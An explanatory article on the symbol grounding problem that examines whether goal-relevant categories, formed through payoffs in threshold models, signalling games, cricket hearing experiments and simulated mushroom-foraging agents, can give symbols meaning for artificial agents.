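# Pragmatic and survival-driven categorisation: can goal-relevant categories ground symbols in artificial agents?

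## The symbol grounding problem and the appeal to goals

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols in a system can mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret it. A computer can store the word "mushroom" and print it in the right places, and its users will know what the word means. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and roboticists have disagreed for more than forty years about whether the word means anything to the computer. Some answers appeal to goals. An agent that benefits from eating some things and is harmed by eating others has a reason to divide what it perceives into at least two classes. On this view, names for those classes would mean something to the agent because the classes matter to it.

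### The dictionary and the room

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which argues against the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. He defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, that explicit rules combine solely on the basis of their shape. The rules are also strings of tokens, and the whole system must be systematically interpretable, with tokens standing for objects and strings describing states of affairs. A thermostat is not a symbol system in this sense because, although it behaves as if it followed a rule about seventy degrees, no token inside it represents that rule. The definition is deliberately strict, yet a system can meet it even if the interpretation exists only in the minds of its users.

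Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only by other Chinese words. A reader who knows no Chinese looks up one string of characters and finds only another string they don't understand. Someone learning Chinese as a second language would find the task very hard but perhaps not hopeless, because they could draw on their first language and their experience of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a reader with no first language, and a machine that has only symbols is in that position. He adds that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. Some symbols must therefore get their meaning from something other than definitions. *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* (Cangelosi and Harnad, 2002) compares this to a currency, whose notes must at some point be exchangeable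 for gold rather than only for more notes.

Harnad began from an argument by the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese characters and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to those that come in, using only their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming characters questions and the outgoing ones answers, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Some critics replied that the computer should be inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters now come from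 the camera and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he does not know this and is still only matching shapes.

People often merge the two arguments. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which still holds that text by itself is ungrounded, puts the dictionary from Harnad's argument inside Searle's room. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism covers connectionist systems (networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections) as well as symbolic ones, whereas Harnad's covers only symbolic systems, and that Harnad expects his problem to have a solution. If a purely symbolic machine does everything its makers want, Harnad sees no reason to demand that its symbols have a meaning of their own, unless someone offers the machine as a model of a mind.

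### Icons, categories, symbols

Harnad agrees with the obvious remedy, which is to connect the symbols to the world, but he thinks it explains almost nothing because picking out the things a symbol refers to is most of the problem. He starts from two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is telling whether two things are the same or different, and how different. Identification is saying what a single thing is, by giving the same response to every member of a class. Someone can tell two horses apart without knowing that either is a horse.

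The first ability needs only what Harnad calls iconic representations, which are internal analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. A system can measure the difference between two patterns by laying one copy over the other and checking the mismatch. The copies are useless for identification because there are far too many of them and they blend into one another, so they don't determine where horses stop and donkeys begin. To identify things, a system needs a filter that keeps the features separating members of a class from the non-members it might confuse them with, and discards the rest. The filter's output is a categorical representation. Evolution may have supplied a few of these filters, but Harnad thinks most are learned.

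Symbolic representations come last, and they are strings of names. Suppose a system can identify horses and stripes and has a name for each. The string "horse and stripes" then defines "zebra", and the system could recognise the first zebra it saw. The new name inherits its grounding from the old ones. Harnad claims only that some names must be elementary, not that "horse" is one of them.

Harnad's scheme therefore depends on categories. Icons cannot connect a name to its class of objects, and symbol strings only pass on whatever grounding they receive. But Harnad calls a set of named categories "just an inert taxonomy", because the names do not yet combine into anything true or false. By that standard, a creature with two cries, one for food and one for poison, has no symbols until it can combine them. Much of the work on goals and categories concerns vocabularies of about this size, so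 in Harnad's terms it can establish at most the grounding of possible symbols.

Harnad would reply to Searle's robot argument that a horse is linked to its category causally, through the senses and a history of dealing with horses, and that no one has to interpret the link. Under his two proposed tests, a grounded system must meet the formal definition of a symbol system and be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admits that passing both would not guarantee meaning as a subject experiences it. This would hardly satisfy Searle, and the two have never resolved their disagreement on this point.

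### Where goals come in

Harnad himself points out that his 1990 account does not explain how the system finds the features that matter. He suggests that a connectionist network could find them if it received icons together with feedback about their correct names. But this feedback presupposes a teacher who already has the categories. If the meaning comes from the teacher's corrections, it is hard to call it the learner's own.

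Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, identifies consequences as another source of correction for the learner. If primroses were edible and all other flowers toxic, he remarks, the consequences of eating flowers would be supervision enough. On this later account, to categorise is to behave differently towards different kinds of things, and his first examples are things we eat, mate with or flee from. Learners need correction, on this account, because the same things can be sorted in different ways, and similarity does not decide among these ways. A table is also furniture, a piece of handiwork and, if everything is sorted into animal, vegetable and mineral, a vegetable. Newborn chicks can be sorted by sex or by species, depending on the sorter's purpose. Harnad cites Satosi Watanabe's theorem that any two things share exactly as many features as any other two if every logically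 possible feature counts equally. Something has to make some features count for more, and consequences can do that.

Vincent Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, brings in goals for a different reason. He argues that an agent using a symbol must be able to use it wrongly, and that without a goal nothing the agent does is a success or a failure, so no use is right or wrong. He treats goals as a minimal requirement for meaning, which puts him at odds with Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi's "Z condition" that a solution presuppose no meaning, inborn or supplied from outside. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) goes further by including goals in its definition of grounding. On this definition, an agent grounds a symbol by experiencing the situations in which its use is relevant, and the agent's goals guide what is relevant. A robot that is never hungry could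 therefore still ground the word "hungry" if its job were to feed hungry people.

Müller treats goals as necessary for semantics but not sufficient, since he says plants and protozoa have goals but no semantics. Anyone who appeals to goals to ground symbols therefore has to explain what else an agent needs before its categories count as meanings. The usual candidates are learning, action and communication with other agents.

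### Mushrooms

Mushrooms are the standard example in this literature. Harnad's *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* uses edible and poisonous mushrooms as the simplest case of a category, a dichotomy. Cangelosi and Harnad later built simulated foragers that had to learn what to do with each kind. A simplified version of the example is enough to define the terms.

A *perceptual space* is a space whose points are possible percepts and whose distances represent perceived differences. For an agent looking at mushrooms that differ visibly only in hue, from yellow (0) to red (1), the space is a line. Real perceptual spaces have more dimensions, and psychologists reconstruct them from people's and animals' responses. Shepard and Kannappan report in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that once an individual has learned to respond to one stimulus,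 its tendency to respond to others falls off roughly exponentially with their distance from the first. Their explanation is that the individual assumes the stimulus lies in a "consequential region", a stretch of the space whose members share some important property, such as being edible, and has to guess how far the region extends.

A *category* is a region of a perceptual space whose points the agent treats alike. A *partition* divides the whole space into categories that do not overlap. Suppose that an agent can eat a mushroom or leave it, and that mushrooms with a hue below 0.6 are edible and the rest are poisonous. A *payoff* is what the agent gains or loses by an action in a given state of the world. In this example, the payoff is +1 for eating an edible mushroom, −10 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for leaving either kind alone, so the best action is to eat those below 0.6 and leave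 the rest. A *goal-relevant partition* has its boundaries where the best action changes, which here means a single boundary at 0.6. The agent may clearly see that a mushroom at 0.1 is yellower than one at 0.5, but this difference does not affect whether it should eat them.

The boundary depends on the agent's purpose. If an agent collected the same mushrooms for dye, poison would not matter, and it might need to separate hues at 0.3 instead, supposing that is where the pigment stops binding to wool. Both partitions are correct, even though the space and the mushrooms are the same.

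The payoffs in the example depend on what a mushroom does to the agent, but the agent sees only the hue. Harnad's essay is about this gap. Russian immigrants around Princeton liked to pick their own mushrooms, and he wondered whether to eat what they served him. The features they relied on had reliably separated edible from poisonous mushrooms at home, but New Jersey has different species that can be confused with one another, so the same features may fail there. He concludes that the features behind any category are provisional, because they hold for the alternatives that the learner has sampled so far. An agent with its boundary at 0.6 is in the same position if it enters a wood where some yellow mushrooms are deadly. Saying that it then *mistakes* a poisonous mushroom for an edible one assumes that its category was about edibility rather than yellowness, the hue it responds to.

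### The proposal in four steps

With these terms the appeal to goals becomes a definite claim:

1. Payoffs fix a partition of the agent's perceptual space.
2. The partition guides what the agent does.
3. Names attach to the cells of the partition, and a population of agents comes to share them.
4. The names thereby mean something to the agents.

Mathematics and simulation can settle much of the first three steps. One can calculate where a boundary ought to fall, place a simulated learner among artificial mushrooms to see where it does fall, and count how often a hearer who receives the word "ba" picks the mushroom the speaker had in mind. Such results do not bear directly on the fourth step, which depends on the word "thereby", and someone could accept steps 1 to 3 in full and still reject it.

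It helps to distinguish three questions about grounding: whether useful categories arise, whether different agents come to share them, and whether they have meaning for the agent that uses them. Writers often answer one and take credit for another. A solitary forager whose category boundary is in the right place shows that useful categories can arise, but not that different agents would come to share them. Two agents might agree to say "ba" for every hue below 0.2 even though nothing that matters to either of them changes at that point, so their category would be shared but useless. Two sorting machines on a factory line could divide mushrooms correctly and exchange labels without error, using payoffs that an engineer typed in, and most people would hesitate to say that the labels mean anything to the machines.

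Müller applies this last point to Luc Steels, whose robots develop vocabularies by interacting with one another, and who declared in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. The robots have bodies and sensors, and no one steers them once an experiment has begun. They do succeed at communicating, but Müller questions whether this is a success for the robots themselves, since the experimenters chose the measure of success and the programmers found the settings that achieve it. He grants that the robots partly model what linguistic communication does, but a model of communication need not communicate, just as a model of lactation produces no milk.

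The third question can be read in more than one way. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) distinguishes physical reference, which was Harnad's concern, from the broader question of how anything inside an agent can be about something. Under Tom Ziemke's still broader formulation, which *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) adopts, an agent's behaviour and underlying mechanisms, as well as its representations, must be meaningful to the agent without help from a designer or observer. Müller separates an easy problem, how to reproduce the abilities and the function that meaning has in creatures like us, from a hard one, how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, which he thinks involves conscious experience. He recommends that researchers work on the easy problem. The four-step proposal is most plausible as an answer to the easy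 problem, since payoffs, boundaries and shared names are all matters of function. But it still needs an account of what makes the function the agent's own, and the machines on the factory line are a fair test of any such account.

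## How payoffs divide a perceptual space

In the mushroom example, every hue was either safe or poisonous, so the best boundary had to fall at 0.6. Foragers seldom have cues that reliable. A hue usually only makes a mushroom more or less likely to be edible. Whether the agent should eat it depends on both the odds and what the agent stands to gain or lose.

### One agent and one choice

Suppose that eating an edible mushroom gains the agent *a*, that eating a poisonous one costs it *b*, and that leaving a mushroom alone gains and costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the mushroom in front of the agent is edible, eating it is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. This is above zero, and the agent should eat, when

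*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Now suppose that in a wood, the probability that a mushroom is edible rises evenly along the hue scale, from 0 at the yellow end to 1 at the red end. A mushroom with a hue of 0.7 then has a 70% chance of being edible. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the threshold is 4/5, and the agent should eat only mushrooms with a hue above 0.8. If the agent acquires some resistance to the poison, so that *b* falls to 1, the threshold drops to 1/2 and the boundary moves to 0.5. A mushroom at 0.7 has then moved from the category to avoid to the category to eat, although its appearance and its odds of being edible are the same.

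A misplaced boundary can turn a gain into a loss. If all hues are equally common, an agent facing the strong poison gains an average of 0.1 per mushroom it meets with its boundary at 0.8. With its boundary at 0.5, it would lose 0.125 per mushroom and would do better to eat none. Too much caution does less harm here. Against the weak poison, an agent gains 0.25 per mushroom with the correct boundary of 0.5 and still gains 0.16 with the needlessly strict one of 0.8.

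Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so doubling both doesn't move the boundary. Hunger changes the ratio. If the agent is starving and a meal is worth 4 to it instead of 1, its boundary against the strong poison also falls to 0.5. The same agent could therefore have good reason to sort the same mushrooms differently when hungry and when fed. When the boundary is at 0.8, the agent leaves many mushrooms that are probably edible, so "to be left" is not the same category as "poisonous", or even "probably poisonous".

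The formula takes *p* as given, but an agent has to obtain it. Winter (1998), in *Evolution, Categorization and Values*, distinguishes the dimensions an organism senses from those that matter to its survival, such as food value, and argues that the two need not correspond. Chemistry sometimes links them, as when ripening changes a fruit's colour. Animals can strengthen the link, because a plant that depends on birds to spread its seeds does better if the birds can see which fruit is ready. Winter remarks that neither sight nor smell provides enough information to identify edible mushrooms. The cue that is easiest to sense may also be a poor predictor, so an organism has to balance how easily it can sense a cue against how well the cue predicts.

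Winter also compares a timid creature, which treats only a small area around its past experience as safe, with a bold one that generalises widely. The bold creature may be wrong about regions it has never visited, and it will stay wrong until it visits them. Caution can also prolong mistakes. Only about one in ten mushrooms above 0.8 is poisonous, so an agent that eats only mushrooms above 0.8 has few chances to notice that the poison has become weaker.

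### One category in two places

In the mushroom wood, a redder mushroom was always a better one to eat, but many payoffs rise and then fall. Suppose a fruit turns from green (0) through red (0.5) to brown (1) as it ripens and rots, and the probability that it is good to eat rises evenly from 0 at green to 1 at red, then falls evenly back to 0 at brown. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the agent should eat any fruit between 0.25 and 0.75 and leave the rest, which fall into two separate stretches, one at each end of the scale.

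Fruits at 0.1 and 0.9 look about as different as two fruits can, but the agent puts them in one category because it would do the same thing with both. An agent that grouped fruit by appearance alone would have no reason to put the green with the brown. Fruits at 0.2 and 0.3 belong to different categories despite looking much alike.

If the agent can remember where a green fruit hangs and come back in a week, it has a reason to distinguish green fruit from brown, because only green fruit is worth a second visit. The best partition then has three categories instead of two, even though the fruit and the agent's eyesight haven't changed.

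### Why categories stay coarse

An agent with two actions never needs more than two categories, because finer distinctions would not change what it does. This is the simplest reason for coarse categories, and it holds even if adding categories takes no extra memory or computation.

Many actions, however, come in degrees. Suppose that soaking a certain mushroom removes its toxin, and that each mushroom has a right soaking time, between 0 and 1 day, which its hue reveals exactly. Too short a soak leaves some poison, and too long a soak washes out the nourishment. Suppose also that the right times are spread evenly over the interval, and that the loss is the square of the difference between the right time and the time the agent chooses. With *n* categories of width 1/*n*, the agent does best to use the time in the middle of each, and its average loss is 1/(12*n*²), so here every additional category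 helps.

The gains from further categories shrink quickly. If each category has a cost of its own, in memory or in time spent learning, the best number is soon reached:

| Categories | Loss from coarseness | Total if each costs 0.02 | Total if each costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.021 | **0.061** | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.069 | **0.039** |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.045 |

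With a penalty of 0.02 per category, the agent should have two categories. At 0.01 it should have three, though three is only slightly better than two. A fourth would be worth adding only if the penalty fell to about 0.004.

The costs in this table are made up, but *Optimal categorization* (Mohlin, 2014) shows how a cost can arise from learning itself. In its model, a person sees one feature of an object and has to predict another. The person places the object in a category and predicts the average value of the second feature among that category's past members. Wide categories group things that differ, so the average fits many of them badly, while narrow categories contain few past cases, so the average depends too much on chance. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off, and the best categorisation minimises the expected error.

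Suppose, in the soaking example, that hue predicts the right soaking time only on average, and that the times for individual mushrooms vary around that average with a variance of 0.24. The agent remembers 12 mushrooms, divided equally among its *n* categories. Averaging the 12/*n* cases in a category gives a squared error of roughly 0.24 divided by the number of cases, so the error from chance is about 0.02*n*. This is equivalent to a penalty of 0.02 per category, so the agent should have two categories. If it remembers 24 mushrooms, the penalty halves and it should have three.

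Mohlin's general results follow the same logic. The best category is wider where the outcome is noisier. It is narrower where the average outcome changes quickly from one place to the next, when objects of that kind are common, or when the person has more past cases to draw on. A beginner with a few crude categories may therefore be making the best use of limited experience. *Categorization and Coordination*, which studies noisy environments, likewise finds that coarse categories can be best for a person with few past experiences.

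Limited experience is one possible source of the disadvantage, and the resources needed to transmit information are another. *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization* (Martínez, 2024) treats categorisation as a compromise between transmitting information accurately and using few resources to do so. Researchers have also measured this kind of compromise in human colour words.

The person in Mohlin's model wants accurate predictions everywhere, but a forager may not. If one mushroom contains twice the lethal dose of a poison and another contains three times the lethal dose, the forager doesn't need to tell them apart. The general point about sample size still applies to foragers, but the category boundaries that give the most accurate predictions may not be the best ones for deciding what to eat.

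### Signals and similar states

Categories also have to be coarse when an agent has only a few signals for passing on what it has perceived. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of this situation, the signalling game, in 1969. One player, the sender, observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act. If the act suits the state, both players receive a payoff, and otherwise neither does. They don't care which signal goes with which state, as long as the receiver chooses the right act.

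In Lewis's game an act is either right or wrong, and a near miss earns nothing. The linguist Gerhard Jäger changed this. The states in his version are points in a space, and the payoff falls gradually as the distance between the state and the act increases. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor calls these "sim-max games", because the players try to maximise the similarity between the two. Jäger, in *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, writes the average payoff as

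Σ π(*m*) · sim(*m*, *R*(*S*(*m*)))

Here *m* is a state and π(*m*) is its probability. *S* gives the sender's signal for each state, *R* gives the receiver's response to each signal, and "sim" measures how similar the response is to the state, equalling 1 when they match exactly.

The soaking problem becomes a sim-max game if two agents share the work. The sender inspects each mushroom and calls out "ba" or "bo", and the receiver, who cannot see the mushroom, chooses how long to soak it. Suppose the receiver soaks for 0.2 of a day on hearing "ba" and 0.6 on hearing "bo". The sender should then call "ba" whenever the right time is nearer to 0.2 than to 0.6, which puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.4. But if "ba" covers 0 to 0.4 and "bo" covers 0.4 to 1, the receiver would do better to soak for 0.2 and 0.7, the midpoints of the two ranges. The sender should respond by moving the boundary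 to 0.45. Further rounds move it to 0.475, then 0.4875, and so on towards 0.5, with soaking times of 0.25 and 0.75. At that point neither agent can improve by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) proves that this is the only such arrangement that uses both words, apart from the same arrangement with the words swapped. With more words, the categories on a line are again equal intervals, and the receiver responds to each with its midpoint. The loss with *n* categories is 1/(12*n*²), so with two words it is 1/48. Jäger and colleagues also point out that alternating between the two players' best responses amounts to k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups.

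The sender uses the signal whose response lies closest to the state. This rule produces a Voronoi tessellation, which assigns every point in a space to the nearest of a set of seeds, here the responses. On a line, the boundaries fall halfway between neighbouring seeds. On a flat surface, they form straight-edged cells, like a map that assigns every house to its closest post office.

Voronoi cells are convex when distance is ordinary straight-line distance. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. For any two seeds, the points closer to one than to the other all lie on one side of a straight boundary, and everything on one side of a straight boundary forms a convex region. A cell is the overlap of such regions, one for each rival seed, and overlaps of convex regions are convex.

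The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has argued that simple adjectives in natural languages usually stand for convex regions of a "conceptual space". "Red", for example, is convex if everything between any two reds is also red. Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, aims to explain this feature by showing that it results from the way communication evolves. But Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues for replacing the convexity requirement with a weaker one.

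### Which partitions survive

Jäger's explanation relies on the replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. O'Connor (2014), in *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, sets out his result for populations whose members act as both sender and receiver. The asymptotically stable states, to which the population returns after a slight disturbance, are those where the senders' categories form the Voronoi tessellation around the receivers' responses. O'Connor adds that the receivers' responses must also be the best ones for the senders' categories, which narrows the possibilities. If all states of the world are equally common and equally important, the surviving categories will be nearly equal in size.

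However, O'Connor reports, from correspondence with Elliott Wagner, that in some sim-max games a population can also stay near a partition that is not a Voronoi tessellation. These partitions have a weaker kind of stability, called Lyapunov stability, in which a slightly disturbed population stays nearby but need not return to the same point. Wagner's results indicate that such partitions are less likely to evolve when there are many states. Since most things an animal perceives vary finely, O'Connor thinks Jäger may be largely right about realistic cases.

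A Voronoi partition need not be the best one either. Jäger and colleagues examine how two words can divide a square space, which could represent mushrooms that vary in hue and size. Cutting the square into two equal rectangles gives an average loss of about 0.104, and cutting it along the diagonal about 0.111. With the diagonal cut, neither player can gain by changing alone, but the cut is unstable because a slightly tilted line can invade the population when senders and receivers adjust together. For a rectangle with sides of 9 and 10 units, cutting across the longer side is best, but a population that cuts across the shorter side is also stable. It loses about 13 per cent more, and no small change would reduce its loss.

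Convention can also keep a slightly wrong boundary in place. On the line from 0 to 1, suppose that everyone puts the boundary at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and soaks mushrooms for 0.35 below it and 0.85 above it. Their average loss is 0.026, compared with 0.021 for the best arrangement. But a lone newcomer who used the best arrangement would lose 0.028 when dealing with them, because they would misunderstand each other about the mushrooms near the boundary. A few such newcomers therefore cannot displace the worse convention, although someone who changed only their soaking times could still do better. A solitary forager with the same boundary would have no such reason to keep it.

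How often each state occurs also affects how the space is divided. When Jäger and colleagues simulated uneven distributions, common states were divided into small cells and rare ones into large cells. In an earlier paper, Jäger considers four common colours placed around a circle so that blue and green are the closest pair, followed by red and yellow. All four are nearly equally frequent, with red slightly ahead and green next. With two signals, the only stable partition groups red with yellow and green with blue.

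To see why, suppose instead that one signal covers red alone and the other covers the remaining three colours. On hearing the second signal, the receiver's best guess is green, the most common of the three. But yellow is closer to red than to green, so the sender does better to use the first signal for yellow too. With three signals there are two stable partitions, and a simulation spent 18,847 of its 20,000 cycles in the one that separates red and yellow and merges green with blue. Jäger calls the choice of numbers "largely stipulative", so the example demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't explain any particular language.

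### Similarity enters through payoffs

O'Connor's analysis resolves an apparent conflict between sim-max games, in which categories come out convex, and the fruit example, in which the best category had two separate regions.

O'Connor applies the game to a single organism. The state is something in the world that affects the senses, the act is the organism's behaviour, and the signal is whatever mental process connects them. O'Connor concedes that this process is hard to specify exactly, but takes perceptual experience to be an important part of it. The game then models how an animal's perceptual categories evolve, and its convex categories suggest that evolution leads animals to group similar things together.

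O'Connor argues that this conclusion does not follow. A sim-max game is defined by a list of states, a list of acts, and a payoff for each pairing of state and act. The mathematics never uses resemblance between states, even though distance in the game looks like a measure of it. If the same acts earn the same payoffs in two states, they are the same point in the game, however different they are in other respects. The model instead supports the conclusion that organisms will come to group together states that call for the same acts.

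The agent that can only eat fruit or leave it should leave both rotten and unripe fruit. If the payoffs are also the same, the two kinds of fruit occupy a single point in O'Connor's sense. The category "to be left" covers two separate regions of the hue scale, but only one region when payoffs determine the distances. Convexity in the game therefore implies convexity in a perceptual space only if similar acts are best for percepts that lie close together. Jäger interprets the states as percepts and, as O'Connor notes, assumes this condition without arguing for it.

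Similar things often call for the same response. A vervet monkey should respond to a leopard 20 feet away as it would to one 21 feet away. But different things may call for the same response too. If one escape pattern works against both leopards and human hunters, vervets don't need separate categories for them. O'Connor finds the same asymmetry in colour vision, where surfaces that reflect light in nearly the same way look alike to people, but so do some that reflect it quite differently. O'Connor therefore takes a middle position on whether payoff-driven categories track reality.

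The influence of payoffs on categories may seem obvious, since evolution favours categories that lead to success, and O'Connor acknowledges that others have reached the same view without game theory. The formal model still seems useful because it gives the argument a mathematical basis and makes its assumptions clear, although the point about payoffs nearly follows from how the game is set up. Jäger's and Wagner's results about which partitions a population can reach and keep are less obvious.

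### The cricket's two kinds of sound

Crickets offer a real case with few categories and high stakes. A flying cricket hears the songs of other crickets, which may lead it to a mate, and the ultrasonic calls of bats hunting it. Sound frequency varies continuously, but Robert Wyttenbach explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *For Decisions on the Fly, Crickets Listen In Carefully* that the cricket can only go towards a sound, go away from it, or ignore it.

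Wyttenbach, May and Hoy (1996) tested whether crickets divide sound frequencies into categories. They played tones of different pitches and recorded which way the crickets steered. The crickets turned towards tones below about 16 kilohertz and away from tones above it. Any animal that approaches some sounds and flees others must change its response somewhere, so this result alone does not show that crickets group sounds into categories. The experimenters therefore also tested whether crickets distinguish between two sounds on the same side of the boundary.

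The experimenters used habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, to test which sounds crickets tell apart. A cricket that repeatedly hears the same ultrasound pulse gradually stops trying to escape. If the escape response returns when a different sound is played, the cricket has registered the difference. Sounds from below the boundary brought the response back, but other frequencies of ultrasound did not. The experimenters concluded that crickets have categorical perception, the effect by which members of one category seem more alike and members of different categories less alike. Researchers had previously known it mainly from human speech.

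The result fits a goal-relevant partition well, since a cricket should flee from a bat whatever the exact pitch of its call. It does not test the threshold formula, because the experiment measured responses, not payoffs. Under the formula, a cricket should flee from doubtful sounds, since missing a mate presumably harms it less than meeting a bat. The habituation test also does not show whether crickets fail to hear the difference between two ultrasound frequencies or hear it and do not react. They do react to a change in direction, as the escape response returns when the pulse comes from the opposite side. A bat's direction, unlike the pitch of its call, affects which way the cricket should fly.

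## Simulated foragers that sort edible from poisonous mushrooms

The cricket experiment tested a category boundary that already existed. In a simulation, researchers can instead start with foragers that have no categories, choose the payoffs, and then look inside the foragers to see what categories have formed. Angelo Cangelosi, first with Domenico Parisi and then with Harnad, built several simulated worlds of mushrooms for this purpose. These simulations bear on the first three steps of the four-step proposal, which are whether payoffs produce categories, whether those categories guide action, and whether a population comes to share names for them.

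### Calls that earn the caller nothing

*The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks* (Cangelosi and Parisi, 1998) describes a population of 100 simulated foragers, each living on a 20-by-20 grid with ten edible and ten poisonous mushrooms. Each forager is controlled by a neural network with fourteen input units, which feed five hidden units, which feed five output units. The weight of each connection determines how strongly one unit affects the next. One input gives the direction of the nearest mushroom, ten describe its appearance, and three carry a signal from another forager. Two outputs control movement, making the forager step forward, turn left or right, or stay put. The other three are each on or off, so the forager can emit eight different signals.

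A forager eats whatever it steps on. An edible mushroom adds 10 units of energy and a poisonous one takes away 11. By the threshold formula, a forager should eat when the probability that a mushroom is edible exceeds 11/21, or about 0.52. Half of the mushrooms are edible, so eating all of them would lose an average of half a unit per mushroom, and a forager has to sort them to gain energy.

These foragers don't learn during their lives, but evolve through a genetic algorithm. At the end of their lives, after 750 time steps, the program ranks them solely by total energy, and the top 20 leave five offspring each. Offspring inherit their parent's connection weights, with random changes to a tenth of them. The first generation has random weights and forages badly, but after 1,000 generations a good forager collected 28 edible mushrooms and only one poisonous one in a test, although no one had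 told any forager which mushrooms to eat.

The mushrooms were fairly easy to sort. Cangelosi and Parisi represented each one as a string of ten digits. Every edible mushroom differs by one digit from 1111100000, and every poisonous one by one digit from 0000011111. Two edible mushrooms therefore differ in at most two digits, while an edible and a poisonous one differ in at least eight. Someone who knew nothing about poison could find the same two classes by grouping the mushrooms by appearance. The simulation shows that selection by payoff can find a useful partition, but not that it can find one that differs from grouping by appearance.

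A forager can see what a mushroom looks like only from a neighbouring cell. From farther away, it perceives only the mushroom's direction, so it has to walk over and check unless another forager helps. Cangelosi and Parisi compared three populations. The first received no signals, and the second received correct signals from the experimenters. In the third, the program picked another forager at random, showed it the mushroom regardless of distance, and passed on whatever signal it emitted. At the end, the foragers without signals averaged a little over 150 units of energy, and those in each of the other two populations averaged over 250. The third population had therefore evolved signals about as useful as the ones the experimenters designed. In one run, foragers mostly emitted 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for poisonous ones. In other runs, they used other pairs of signals.

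Hearers evolved to respond to the calls because they benefit from them, but a speaker in this world gains nothing by calling accurately. Cangelosi and Parisi explain useful calling as a by-product of categorisation. The same hidden units drive both movement and signalling. Selection for good foraging makes these units respond in one way to all edible mushrooms and in another to all poisonous ones. The output connections then tend to turn the two patterns into different signals, even if the signals benefit nobody.

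Foragers in the population without signals still had signal outputs, but the program ignored them. Cangelosi and Parisi scored these outputs on whether the foragers used a single signal for each class, different signals for the two classes, and the same signals as one another. In the run they describe, the score began to rise around generation 450, just as foraging suddenly improved. The score fell for a while around generation 950 with no loss of energy. They attribute this fall to random drift in the connections that produce the signals.

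### Keeping the calls honest

Mirolli and Parisi argue in *How can we explain the emergence of a language* that the by-product account can explain why one forager calls consistently, but not why different foragers use the same calls. They suggest that the foragers also need similar connection weights, which they tend to have when most of them descend from a few ancestors.

In their own, simpler simulation, a forager walks along a corridor of 11 cells with a mushroom at the end. It gains 30 units for eating an edible mushroom, loses 5 for eating a poisonous one, and loses 1 for every step. Without calls from other foragers, it has to take nine steps towards each poisonous mushroom before it can recognise it, which limits its score to 55 per cent of the maximum. With calls from randomly chosen members of the population, the average was only about 65 per cent, because useful calls kept emerging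 and then collapsing. Once hearers relied on the calls, a forager that called badly still benefited from others' good calls while misleading its rivals. Bad callers multiplied, so hearers that ignored calls did better, and the cycle began again.

Mirolli and Parisi found three changes that helped. In the first, the speaker was sometimes the hearer's full sibling, so good calling benefited foragers with the same genes. Using siblings in a tenth of the trials worked nearly as well as using them in all. In the second, the young learned both foraging and calling by imitating a parent. A forager that learned too little to call well also foraged badly, so bad callers could not take over. In the third, the speaker called once and left, and the hearer had to repeat the call to itself as a reminder while it walked. Accurate calls then benefited the forager that made them, and scores ranged from 78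 to 95 per cent of the maximum.

The by-product account can still explain how useful calls begin, as Mirolli and Parisi (2008) argue in *How producer biases can favor the evolution of communication*. Mirolli (2010), in *Producer biases and kin selection in the evolution of communication*, adds that communicating mainly with kin can keep the calls useful. A robot experiment also suggests that kinship helps. CORDIS's *Robots provide clues to evolution of communication* describes 100 colonies of ten robots that could emit blue light and foraged among sources of food and poison over 500 generations. Communication evolved quickly where the robots were close relatives or where selection acted mainly on whole colonies. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved deceptive signals instead.

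These results add a condition to the third step of the proposal. Rewards for eating the right mushrooms can lead each forager to sort them into good categories, and even to begin naming those categories, but the names last only if speakers also benefit from accurate calls or share genes with foragers who do.

### Toil and theft

Cangelosi and Harnad made the categories harder to find and let the foragers learn during their lives. Their grid also has 20 by 20 cells, but it holds 40 mushrooms. Each mushroom can have any of five features, only two of which matter. A forager should eat mushrooms with black spots on top and mark the location of those with a dark stalk. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should eat it, mark its location, and return later. If it has neither, the forager should do nothing.

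The experimenters explain these rules with a story. Mushrooms with dark stalks give off a toxin that hurts when inhaled. Digging in the earth straight away prevents the harm and leaves the mark. Where a mushroom has both features, many more of the same kind will soon grow.

Grouping mushrooms by overall appearance would fail here, because two that require the same action can differ in all three irrelevant features, while two that require different actions may differ in only one feature. The forager has to find out which features matter, the problem Harnad's 1990 account left open.

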